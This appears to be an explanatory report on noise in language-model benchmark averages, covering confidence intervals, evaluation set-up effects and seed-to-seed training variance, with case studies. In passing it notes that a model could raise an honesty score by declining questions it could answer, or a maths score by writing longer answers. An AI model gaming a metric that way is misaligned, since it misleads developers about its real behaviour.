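# Noise in average benchmark scores, and how to tell whether a training change helped a language model

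## The question a benchmark average is asked to answer

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it by feeding it a very large amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. They then test what the model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks cover school and university knowledge, while others cover mathematics, programming or following exact instructions. Developers usually run a suite of benchmarks and average the scores.

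Most people see benchmark averages in rankings of finished models, but developers also use them to decide how to build a model. Theory settles few of the many choices about data and settings, so developers try a change and, if the average goes up, conclude that it helped. At the Allen Institute for AI, researchers train small models to check a dataset or a design decision, then scale up the options that did best. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) calls benchmarks the key decision-making tool at each step. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, even attributes every training decision to benchmark numbers, from the data mixture to which model to release.

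### How a developer decides

A recipe is the full specification of a training run except for its random choices, such as the order in which the data arrive. A run is one execution of a recipe and yields one model. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices, either in a training run or in the sampling of a model's answers. During a run, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. A training change is a deliberate difference between two recipes, such as new data, a new objective or a new setting. To judge a change, a developer trains one model with it and one without it, scores both on the same suite and compares their averages.

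Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a routine for testing training changes. The team starts from a recipe that already works, the baseline, and tests one promising change against it. If the change helps, it becomes part of the baseline that the next change has to beat. The playbook's rule is never to change anything without a test showing that it helps. A change can also qualify by making the model faster or cheaper, provided performance does not drop beyond a set limit. Small errors matter more in this routine than in a single experiment, because a change accepted by luck stays in the baseline for every later comparison.

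Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. Post-training turns the result into something a person can use. It typically begins with supervised finetuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference tuning follows, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check. This report uses "alignment tuning" to mean post-training that is meant to change how a model behaves.

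*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents both stages for a family of open models. Late in the base model's training, the team tested candidate datasets with short runs called microanneals. In a standard microanneal, they continued training on a mixture of 5 billion tokens of candidate data and 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared the result with a model that had continued on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Adding a set of multiple-choice questions made from Reddit threads raised scores on a group of non-science benchmarks by more than 2 points, and the team included the set in the final mixture. For mathematics alone, they tested 25 data sources in about 80 microanneals.

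In post-training they had to decide whether to start reinforcement learning from the finetuned model or the preference-tuned one. They tried both for 1,000 steps and scored each resulting model once on ten benchmarks. The averages were 71.9 and 74.1, and they chose the preference-tuned start. When they chose among the last candidates for their chat model, they ranked checkpoints by average score first, then looked at answer length and the results of informal manual testing.

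### Two kinds of average

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) splits evaluation into selecting the items, scoring the model on each, and aggregating the item scores into one number. In the simplest case, the model scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the benchmark score is the mean of these scores, usually written as a percentage.

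With several benchmarks there are two ways to go on. The macro-average takes the mean of the benchmark scores, so that each benchmark has equal weight. The pooled average, or micro-average, throws all the items together and takes the mean over items, so that a long benchmark counts for more than a short one. The two can disagree about whether a model improved. Take a mathematics benchmark of 1,000 items and an instruction-following benchmark of 100, and a training change that helps with the one and hurts the other:

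| | Before the change | After the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (1,000 items) | 600 right, 60.0% | 620 right, 62.0% | +2.0 |
| Instruction following (100 items) | 70 right, 70.0% | 65 right, 65.0% | −5.0 |
| Macro-average | 65.0% | 63.5% | −1.5 |
| Pooled average | 60.9% | 62.3% | +1.4 |

Both calculations are correct. The pooled average is the share of all items that the model got right, so each skill's weight depends on how many questions were written for it. The macro-average weights the two skills equally, which gives each instruction-following item ten times the weight of a mathematics item. The choice between them can reverse the sign of the measured change, so a report of "the average" is incomplete unless it says which one was used.

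Both kinds of average are in use. The widely used scoring tool lm-evaluation-harness pools by default. According to its *Groups & Benchmarks*, MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects, gets a pooled score, so a subject with 200 questions counts more than one with 50. Ettinger and colleagues sort their base-model benchmarks into groups such as mathematics and code and take a macro-average within each group. The choice often matters less on real data than in the table above. *TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting sensory qualities of food, has 24 product categories of between 5 and 18 products. Weighting the categories equally lowered the scores of its twelve models by up to 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rankings under the two weightings had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean identical order, and the same model came first in both. From here on, "suite average" means the macro-average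 over benchmarks.

### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation of a set of numbers measures how far they typically lie from their mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The standard error of an estimate, here a mean score, is the standard deviation the estimate would show over many repeated measurements. For a mean over *n* independent items, the standard error equals the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of *n*.

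Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 items correctly. The mean is 0.5, and every item scores either 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The standard error is 0.5 divided by the square root of 100, which is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Four times as many items would halve it to 2.5 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same figures to make the point that a second model that gets 52 of the 100 right is not reliably better than the first. This holds even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question, because another 100 questions of the same kind could easily shift the counts by more than two.

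This calculation treats the items as a sample. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) argues for this because the quantity of interest is the average over all the questions the benchmark's makers could have written, and the observed score is an estimate of it. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score will contain that average about 95% of the time.

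Repeating the measurement could mean testing the same model on the same items again, testing it on new items, or training the model again. Each kind of repetition has its own standard error, and you can't infer one from another.

### A rise of 0.2 points

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A team has a model that has been through supervised finetuning and is about to go through preference tuning. The team replaces some of the old preference pairs with new ones, in which the preferred answer admits to not knowing something and the rejected answer bluffs. It trains one model on the old data and one on the new, then scores each model once on ten benchmarks: four of knowledge and reasoning, two of mathematics, two of programming, one of instruction following and one of honesty. The average score is 62.4 with the old data and 62.6 with the new. If the team's rule is to keep any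 change that raises the average, it keeps the new data.

Five premises stand between that rise and the conclusion that the new data helped.

A difference in average score is evidence that one model is better only if scoring the same two models again would give a similar difference. A model that samples its answers will get some questions right on one run and wrong on another, which is answer-sampling noise. The scores also depend on which questions of a given kind the ten benchmarks happen to include, which is question-sampling noise. Either could produce a gap between two equally good models.

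The difference in scores would also have to be similar if the team trained both models again. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce models with somewhat different scores, even when nobody has changed the data. How much this run-to-run variance matters depends on what the team wants to know. If it only has to choose which of these two models to release, it can compare them and ignore seeds. But the team will want to use what it learns about the data in its next model. That requires a claim about the recipe, and the team has only one run of each recipe.

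The benchmarks must also be sensitive to what the team changed. A benchmark's sensitivity is how far its expected score moves in response to a given training change. There is no obvious reason why pairs about bluffing should affect how well a model solves programming problems. Ettinger and colleagues note that small models may do no better than random guessing on mathematics, code and multiple-choice tests, in which case even a real improvement in the data may not change the score.

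The average also has to represent its parts. When the same researchers compared an older set of preference data with an updated one, the averages over nine benchmarks were 55.5 and 55.4. But with the updated data, the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, rose from 35.2 to 47.5, while scores on six other benchmarks fell, including the instruction-following test IFEval, which dropped from 84.5 to 80.8. Someone who saw only the averages would have concluded that the two datasets had much the same effect.

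Finally, the scores must track the behaviour the developers want. If the honesty benchmark gives credit for every "I don't know", a model can raise its score by declining questions it could have answered. Similarly, Ettinger and colleagues observed that scores on two mathematics benchmarks rise as answers get longer, so when checkpoints tied, they relied on other benchmarks to avoid choosing a long-winded model.

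Each of these premises can fail on its own. A difference may persist however often the model is rescored and retrained, and still come from a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing. Or the new pairs may have made the model much more honest, but nine of the ten benchmarks could not detect it. So a flat average is weak evidence that a change did nothing, for some of the same reasons that a small rise is weak evidence that it helped.

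### Noise and bias

A score can be wrong because of noise or bias. Noise varies from one repetition to the next with no fixed direction, so the deviations tend to cancel over many repetitions, and the standard error of the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions. Bias shifts every score in the same direction, so repetition doesn't reduce it.

Lambert gives several examples of bias. The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam included a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth, with oganesson as the official answer. Oganesson is a synthetic element, probably a solid, and physicists have made only about five atoms of it. A model that gives the chemically correct answer is marked wrong every time the test is run. Formatting can also introduce bias. A model's score can fall from 60% to nearly zero if its answers aren't in the format the scoring program looks for. A third source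 is contamination, the presence of test items in the training data. Researchers at the Allen Institute found overlap between UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness.

When a developer compares two models, a bias matters if it affects them differently. A wrong answer key usually makes both models lose the same item, so the error largely cancels in the difference between their scores. Contamination in the new training data would remain in that difference. If the laboratory's new preference pairs included questions from its honesty benchmark, the honesty score would tend to rise with every seed and on every rescoring, and more repetitions would make the team more confident in a gain it had misinterpreted.

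Wang points out that repeated evaluation on a fixed set of questions can neither reveal nor reduce the noise that comes from the choice of questions. The same is true of varying the training seed while the questions stay fixed. If a team uses the same ten benchmarks for a year, the same chance selection of questions affects all its decisions, so for that team question-sampling noise behaves much like a bias.

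## How much a score moves when the model stays the same

Before the team in the example credits its new data with the 0.2-point rise, it needs to know how much a score moves when the model doesn't change. If the team measures the same weights again, answer-sampling noise, question-sampling noise and changes in the test set-up can all move the score.

### Question noise and answer noise

Wang treats each scored answer as the result of two random draws. The first picks a question from a large pool of similar questions, and the second picks one of the answers the model might give to it. The probability that the model answers question *i* correctly is *pᵢ*, and the average of these probabilities over the pool is *p*. For example, *pᵢ* might be 0.98 for an easy question and 0.05 for a hard one.

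Variance is the square of the standard deviation. By the law of total variance, a standard result, the variance of a score that arises in two steps is a sum:

total variance = variance of the expected score from question to question + average variance of the answers to a given question

The question-to-question term is question-sampling noise, and the other term is answer-sampling noise. For items that score 1 or 0, the two terms add up to *p*(1 − *p*). The expected score on question *i* is *pᵢ*, so the question-sampling term is the average of (*pᵢ* − *p*)², which equals the average of *pᵢ*² minus *p*². The answers to question *i* have variance *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), so the answer-sampling term is *p* minus the average of *pᵢ*². Adding the two terms cancels the average of *pᵢ*² and leaves *p* − *p*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*).

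So the total depends only on the model's average accuracy, while the split depends on how consistent the model is. Here are three models that all score 50% on true-or-false questions:

| Model | *pᵢ* | Question part | Answer part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on half the questions, always wrong on the rest | 1 or 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Usually right on half, usually wrong on the rest | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
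| Guesses every time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The perfectly consistent model gets the same score every time it answers the same questions, but its score would vary as much as the guesser's if each run used a new set of questions.

Developers can change how much of the noise comes from the answers and how much from the questions by adjusting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, most of the noise came from the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same. A lower temperature therefore makes a score more repeatable without making it a better guide to how the model would do on other questions.

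In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both parts of the variance for 16 models. Each model attempted 99 recent programming problems five times, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five. For the median model, differences between problems made up about three quarters of the variance of a single attempt. The part from differences between answers to the same problem would be larger at a higher temperature, or with more problems of middling difficulty.

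### The standard error of one score

When a model answers each of *N* independent right-or-wrong questions once, the total variance of *p*(1 − *p*) gives its score this standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

| Questions | A benchmark of about this size | Standard error at 50% | Standard error at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AIME, one year of a school mathematics contest | 9.1 points | 5.5 points |
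| 164 | HumanEval, short programming problems | 3.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | MMLU | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |

A HumanEval score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%. A benchmark would need 250,000 questions for a rise of 0.2 points to equal two standard errors of a single score near 50%. Comparing two models question by question lowers the number of questions needed.

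If the model answers each question *K* times and the developer averages the results, the answer part of the variance shrinks by a factor of *K*, but the question part doesn't change.

Whether the error bar should include the question part depends on what the score is for. Wang describes a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the question part can be left out because the aim is to get those questions right. Similarly, someone who wants a model to solve a particular open problem in mathematics doesn't care about other problems of the same kind. The standard error is then √(answer part / *N*). But the team in the example needs to include the question part, because it wants a model that admits ignorance to its users, who will ask about things that are not in the honesty benchmark.

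Confusing these aims can make an interval too narrow or too wide. A developer who runs five attempts at each of 99 problems might put 495 into the formula, as if every result were independent. Zhou and colleagues found that the resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, because a fifth attempt at the same problem adds little information about other problems. For a claim about only those 99 problems, the interval was about twice as wide as it should be, because it included lasting differences in difficulty as noise. With the right intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking were too close to tell which was better.

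### Scoring the same models three times

While developing Olmo 3, the Allen Institute team measured how much scores moved on repetition. It scored 14 models three times on each benchmark, took the standard deviation of each model's three scores, and averaged over the models. Lambert gives the main results in the lecture, and Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has a fuller list, from which these come:

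| Benchmark | Subject | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1.48 |
| AlpacaEval 3 | Chat quality | 1.24 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 0.88 |
| AIME 2024, mean of 32 answers per item | Contest mathematics | 0.54 |
| HumanEvalPlus | Programming | 0.46 |
| LiveCodeBench, mean of 10 answers per item | Programming | 0.29 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 0.25 |
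| MMLU | Knowledge | 0.22 |
| PopQA | Factual questions | 0.16 |

Ettinger and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6. They report that their reasoning models' output degenerated quickly at low temperatures, so they could not practically avoid this variation by setting the temperature to 0.

If the same model is scored twice, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score. For GPQA, the standard deviation of this difference is 2.1 points. A 2.1-point shift on one of ten benchmarks moves their average by 0.2 points, which is the entire rise in the example.

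LiveCodeBench's figure is low because the team averaged ten answers per item. They did this because the benchmark was noisy and took little compute to run. Averaging ten independent answers divides the answer noise by √10, so with one answer per item the figure would have been about 0.9, close to IFEval's. A similar calculation for AIME gives about 3 points with one answer per item, instead of 0.54.

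Other developers find a similar pattern. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, three runs per benchmark differed by less than 1 point in almost 90% of cases. The standard deviation averaged 0.2 points or less on the large benchmarks and 3.1 on the most variable one.

All of these figures omit question-sampling noise, because every repetition used the same questions. The omission matters most for AIME, which has only 30 questions. A model that scores 50% on it has a total standard error of 9.1 points with one answer per question. If the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, all 9.1 points come from the choice of questions, and averaging 32 answers per question removes none of that noise. If such a model typically has 3 points of answer noise instead, the question part is still about 8.6 points (the square root of 9.1² − 3²). Using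 AIME's 0.54 as the margin of error for next year's contest would therefore understate the uncertainty by a factor of about 16.

Repeated scores can also vary more than the formula predicts. This is most common with agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tool-use tests, reports 23 runs of the same 95 tasks from a benchmark called LiveMCPBench, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The formula gives 4.7 points for a mean score of 69.4% on 95 tasks, and that includes noise from choosing the tasks, which these runs did not have. Twenty-three runs are too few to measure the excess precisely, but Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, also found signs of excess variation on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, another tool-use benchmark.

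The formula assumes that items succeed or fail independently. A slow server can make many tasks fail in the same run, and the score then varies more than it would if the failures were independent. In LiveMCPBench, the grading also changes from run to run, because a model generates new marking criteria for each task before judging the result.

### Small benchmarks and the normal approximation

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent results approximately follows a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is poor for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items and usually makes their error bars too short.

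The fault is clearest when scores are close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies that the model would never get a question wrong. If it gets 28 out of 30, the interval runs from 84.4% to an impossible 102.3%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the approximation more generally by drawing true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 100%, simulating test results for each, and counting how often the interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates the spread by resampling the observed items, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

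The recommended replacements are the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy *p* within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from *p*. For 28 right answers out of 30, it runs from 78.7% to 98.2%. The Bayesian method starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. After *S* right answers out of *N*, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 out of 20, both intervals start at about 84%.

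The simulation favored the Bayesian method by drawing the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution the method assumes. But Bowyer and colleagues also tried cases where most models were very good or very bad, and the method's coverage generally didn't fall below that of the normal approximation. Wang agrees that the approximation is weak on small tests, but considers its errors at 100 questions significant only in the tails. They hardly matter in the middle of the scale, where a score of 50 out of 100 gives a normal interval of 40.2% to 59.8% and a Wilson interval of 40.4% to 59.6%. The choice of method matters more when a small test produces a score near 0 or 100%, for instance when a model refuses all 20 harmful requests.

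Both replacements still assume that questions are independent. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage may get them all wrong, so 100 questions on 20 passages carry less information than 100 separate ones. In simulations of this case with few questions, normal intervals contained the true score less often than they should, even with a standard adjustment for the grouping. A Bayesian model that represented the groups produced intervals with the right coverage.

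### Changes in the test set-up

So far the test conditions have stayed the same, but in practice they often vary. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) introduced a documented scoring standard in 2024 because researchers were scoring the same models on the same benchmarks in different ways, and claims about which model was best often weren't reproducible.

Evaluations of the same model can use differently worded prompts. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question science test, and found that they used different instructions and default temperatures between 0 and 1. It then tested one model, gpt-oss, with various prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Repeating a single implementation produced a similar spread, so Epoch AI could not attribute the differences to the prompts. A prompt can also change without anyone editing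 it, because some systems insert the current date into a model's hidden instructions. *Dating the Model* (2026) identifies this date as a source of variation in scores.

A scoring program then has to find the final answer in the model's text. Lambert notes that answers appear in a typeset box in one public set of mathematics training data, and after the words "The answer is:" in another. Training on one of these sets may therefore change a model's score under a strict extraction rule without changing its ability at mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues wrote a single set of extraction patterns to cover many phrasings.

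For open-ended work, another model often acts as the judge. Ettinger and colleagues replaced AlpacaEval's usual judge, GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4.1, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from the usual judge. Scores from the same judge can also vary. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of building web applications, had three models build each of six applications five times and, separately, had the judge score a fixed set of applications five times. For two of the models, about 92% of the variance came from differences between the applications they built. For the third, it was 73.5%, and rescoring alone contributed a standard error of 3 points.

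The software that runs the model can also change the score. A server usually processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one the model picks, even at temperature 0, and everything after it may differ. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature 0 fluctuated by double-digit percentages. Special software can make the outputs identical from run to run.

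Cruder faults can also change a score. Lambert describes three bugs in an inference engine, the program that runs a model, that kept the success rate of Kimi K2's tool calls below 20%. Fixing them raised it to 99.9% with the same weights. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) studies the choice of engine itself as a source of variation. When Epoch AI ran open models through different hosting companies, some companies cut answers short or returned errors, which counted as wrong answers.

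An agent's score also depends on the machine it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest one. Raising the limit to about three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes on tasks the model would have failed anyway, and the score didn't change significantly. Beyond that, the model could use methods that the lower limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Time limits can matter more. According to Lambert, allowing three to five times as long on Terminal-Bench 2 raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points.

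Any of these differences biases the comparison if it affects only one version. For example, if the team scores its old-data model, upgrades its inference engine, and then scores only the new-data model, the difference in scores combines the effects of the data and the upgrade. To separate the two, the team has to rescore the old-data model on the new engine.

Holding the set-up fixed removes effects that are the same for both versions, and these can be large. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting the faults raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the agents' rankings before and after the corrections had a correlation of 0.958.

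Fixing the set-up doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions or make answer noise cancel out. Wang warns that fixing the sampling seed works only for exactly the same model. Two versions of a model assign different probabilities to tokens, so the same seed can soon lead to different answers.

A fixed set-up can still give one approach an advantage. One Terminal-Bench task requires fitting a statistical model. Under a tight memory limit, an agent that starts by installing the standard data-science packages runs out of memory before writing any of the solution, while one that programs the mathematics from scratch can finish. In the team's case, the new preference pairs might teach the model to write "I'm not certain, but probably B". If the scoring program accepts only "The answer is B", the new version will lose points for correct answers every time the team rescores it.

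Anthropic recommends setting a range of resource limits within which scores differ by no more than noise. The Terminal-Bench team followed this method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample time, memory and processing power, then chose limits that didn't affect the results.

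## How much a score moves when the same recipe is trained again

The team has trained only one model on each dataset, so even a perfect measurement of the two models would not show whether the new preference pairs helped. A rise of 0.2 points is weak evidence that they did until the team knows how far apart two runs on the same data usually score.

### Why identical recipes give different models

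Training changes the weights in many small steps, each starting from where the last one ended, so a small early difference affects every later step. The seed creates such differences in two main ways: it sets the random starting values of new weights and the order of the training examples. In pretraining, all the weights are new. Finetuning starts from an existing model, but many teams use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the existing weights and trains small added matrices, some of which start from random values.

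Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance, because the model generates the answers it learns from. Typically, the model samples several answers to each problem, a checking program rewards some of them, and the update makes the rewarded answers more likely. If the model happens to sample a good problem-solving approach early in a run, it will use that approach more often and be rewarded for it more. In another run of the same recipe, the model may hardly ever sample that approach.

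An error bar computed over items includes none of this. It comes from one model's answers, which contain no information about how the next run would turn out. For a newly trained model that answers each of *N* questions once, the variance of the score is roughly

run-to-run variance + (question part + answer part) / *N*

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces the error from sampling questions, but not the variation between training runs. Suppose the run-to-run standard deviation is 1 point and the benchmark has 10,000 questions, which gives a sampling standard error of 0.5 points for a score near 50%. The total standard error is then 1.1 points (the square root of 1² + 0.5²). With a million questions, it would still be 1.0 points.

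### Three runs of a Greek reasoning model

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe what happened when they overlooked this variation. They finetuned open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to write out their reasoning in Greek before answering. The main test had 1,000 Greek items in mathematics, commonsense and logic, and the headline score was the mean over the three subjects. Alibaba's Qwen model scored 77.2 before any finetuning, and the best of 15 finetuned versions scored 76.5. For several weeks they attributed the lower score to a fault in their data and built five more training sets, none of which helped.

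Then they trained one version of the Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the data. All three models answered the same questions at temperature 0.

| | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
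| Greek share of the trace | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores have a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. The developers had been interpreting differences of up to 6.3 points between single runs. The choice of 1,000 items alone implies an error of about ±3.4 points, and the developers judged the variation from training to be roughly twice as large. Before this check, they had in effect assumed that the noise was zero. They report that the check required one additional training run and overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

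Large run-to-run variance also weakens findings of no effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos predicted that training on 15,607 examples selected for well-structured reasoning would beat training on the same number drawn at random by more than 2 points. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0 respectively, and they concluded that selection does nothing. But if each score can change by several points with the seed, they could easily have missed a true benefit of 2 or 3 points.

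One difference in accuracy was unlikely to be noise. Half of the training data contained reasoning traces, and the other half contained ordinary conversations. Six runs that used only the reasoning half averaged 73.6, while nine that went on to train on a mixture of both halves averaged 66.7. Randomly dividing the 15 scores into groups of six and nine would produce a gap that large only 0.08% of the time. The 6.9-point gap is smaller than the range among the three seeds, but averages over many runs vary less than single runs do. However, the runs came from the project's history and used different versions of the data. When the developers compared only runs with the same version, they had too few for a clear answer (*p* = 0.125, when the lowest possible value was 0.0625).

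### Effects larger than the variation

Accuracy hardly changed, but the finetuning had large effects on how the models reasoned. Before it, none of the Qwen model's traces on the 1,000 Greek questions were in Greek, counting a trace as Greek if at least 90% of its letters were Greek. The four released models reasoned in Greek on 97.4% to 98.1% of Greek questions, and where the developers tested English questions, the traces were in English. A different seed could not plausibly account for a move from 0% to 98%, so a single run is good evidence of the effect. How much run-to-run variance matters depends on the size of the effect a team is looking for.

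The developers measured six things: correctness, the language of the trace, its length, whether the model finished within the token limit, the number of intermediate conclusions, and how often it used far more words than a question needed. They rejected any behavioural measure that correlated at 0.6 or more with trace length, because it may only reflect length. This removed three of the original measures, including one that had seemed to show the finetuned models repeating themselves 29 times less often. The measure of excess words passed this test, and it fell sharply after finetuning. On questions that at least 80% of the versions answered correctly, the original Qwen model wrote at least three times the typical length 98% of the time, compared with between 0.2% and 12% for the finetuned versions.

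The three seeds gave the same language every time, but that is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because the measure was at its maximum. It could not rise, and a run would have to go badly wrong to lower it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point this out and put more weight on trace length, which could have risen or fallen but stayed between 132 and 152 words.

Behavioural measures are not generally steady either. The share of answers missing the requested final line, which measures instruction following, went from 3% to 41% when only the seed changed. That is the most worrying result in the table for a team that tunes models to follow instructions.

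### Steady variation or an occasional failure

Two of the three runs finished within 0.2 points of each other, and the third, seed 43, finished almost 8 points lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect an occasional failure rather than even scatter around a mean, and the details support them. Most of the drop came from logic. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the logic score is the average of the model's success rates on those three classes. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model had begun to answer "unknown" instead. Its results on the other two classes stayed the same. Losing 67 points in one of the three classes lowers the logic score by about 22 points, which lowers the average across three subjects by about 7.5. A single shift in the model's default answer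 can therefore produce a gap like the one seen with seed 43.

If scores scatter evenly with a standard deviation of 4.4, two single runs of the same recipe typically differ by several points. If instead one run in three loses 8 points and the rest are nearly identical, then 56% of pairs of runs show almost no gap and 44% show a gap of about 8 points. In half of the pairs with a gap, or 22% of all pairs, the second run scores about 8 points higher, which looks like an improvement even though nothing has changed.

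A team could also handle occasional failures by checking each run for a sign of one, such as a sudden rise in "unknown" answers, and repeating any run that shows it. But if the new recipe fails more often than the old one, repeating the failed runs hides a real disadvantage, so the team would need to report each recipe's failure rate along with the scores of its successful runs.

Three runs are too few to tell which explanation is right. One failure in three is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Ten runs with the same estimated standard deviation would narrow the interval to between 3.0 and 8.0 points, and 20 runs to between 3.3 and 6.4. The assumption of a normal distribution is doubtful here, because a recipe that occasionally fails doesn't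 produce one.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran some recipes many more times in *Probe with Participation Trophies* and found that the scores can be lopsided. They trained partly trained checkpoints of OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion weights, for 500 more steps using reinforcement learning with rewards assigned at random, then tested the models on synthetic arithmetic problems. From a checkpoint that began at 13.5%, eight runs gained 26.8 points on average. Four of them finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four gained at most about 4 points on average.

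Another experiment used answers and random rewards prepared in advance, and 16 runs from the same checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average. The best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, so the other fifteen gained an average of only about 0.4 points. If many teams each ran this recipe once, most would probably conclude that it does very little, while one in sixteen would think it had made a major discovery.

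Random rewards are an extreme case, since they don't steer a model towards right answers. But scores still varied widely when Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead. Four runs from an earlier checkpoint finished between 61.5% and 90.5%, with a mean of 82.0%. The middle two therefore averaged 88%, so one run fell far below the other three, as in the Greek study.

The same experiments show that run-to-run variance depends on the recipe, so a spread measured for one recipe can be badly wrong for another. Mao and colleagues trained one checkpoint, which started at 20.5%, on questions made of random tokens, with 32 seeds in each of two conditions. The best run reached 68.5% when they kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but every score they recorded was between 14.5% and 23% when they removed it.

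### How often a single run credits a useless change

Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, study contests in which people or AI agents submit improvements to shared code, and any submission that beats the current best becomes the new baseline. This is close to the routine in Hugging Face's playbook. Zanolini and Le tested a submission that only renamed a variable, which could not have any effect on the model. They trained a small language model and scored how well it predicted text it had not seen. In 20 comparisons, each between one run of the submission and one fresh run of the baseline, the submission won 8 times.

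If the noise is the same for both versions and any improvement is accepted, the expected rate is one half, because either of two draws from the same distribution is equally likely to be higher. The observed 8 out of 20 is consistent with that (95% Wilson interval 22% to 61%). The experiment used one small model on one machine, but this reasoning applies to any training run.

An accepted change also looks better than it is, because a lucky run is more likely to pass the check. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 4.4 points, a change that has no effect but passes a single-run check will appear to help by 5 points on average. In a simulated contest, Zanolini and Le found that the gains measured on the runs used to decide which changes to accept added up to more than twice the true gains.

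Requiring a minimum gain reduces the number of false acceptances. In one design, each side had three runs and the submission had to win by about one standard error of the difference, which let through 16% of useless changes. But setting this margin requires knowing the noise, and the standard deviations of the recipes studied differed by a factor of ten.

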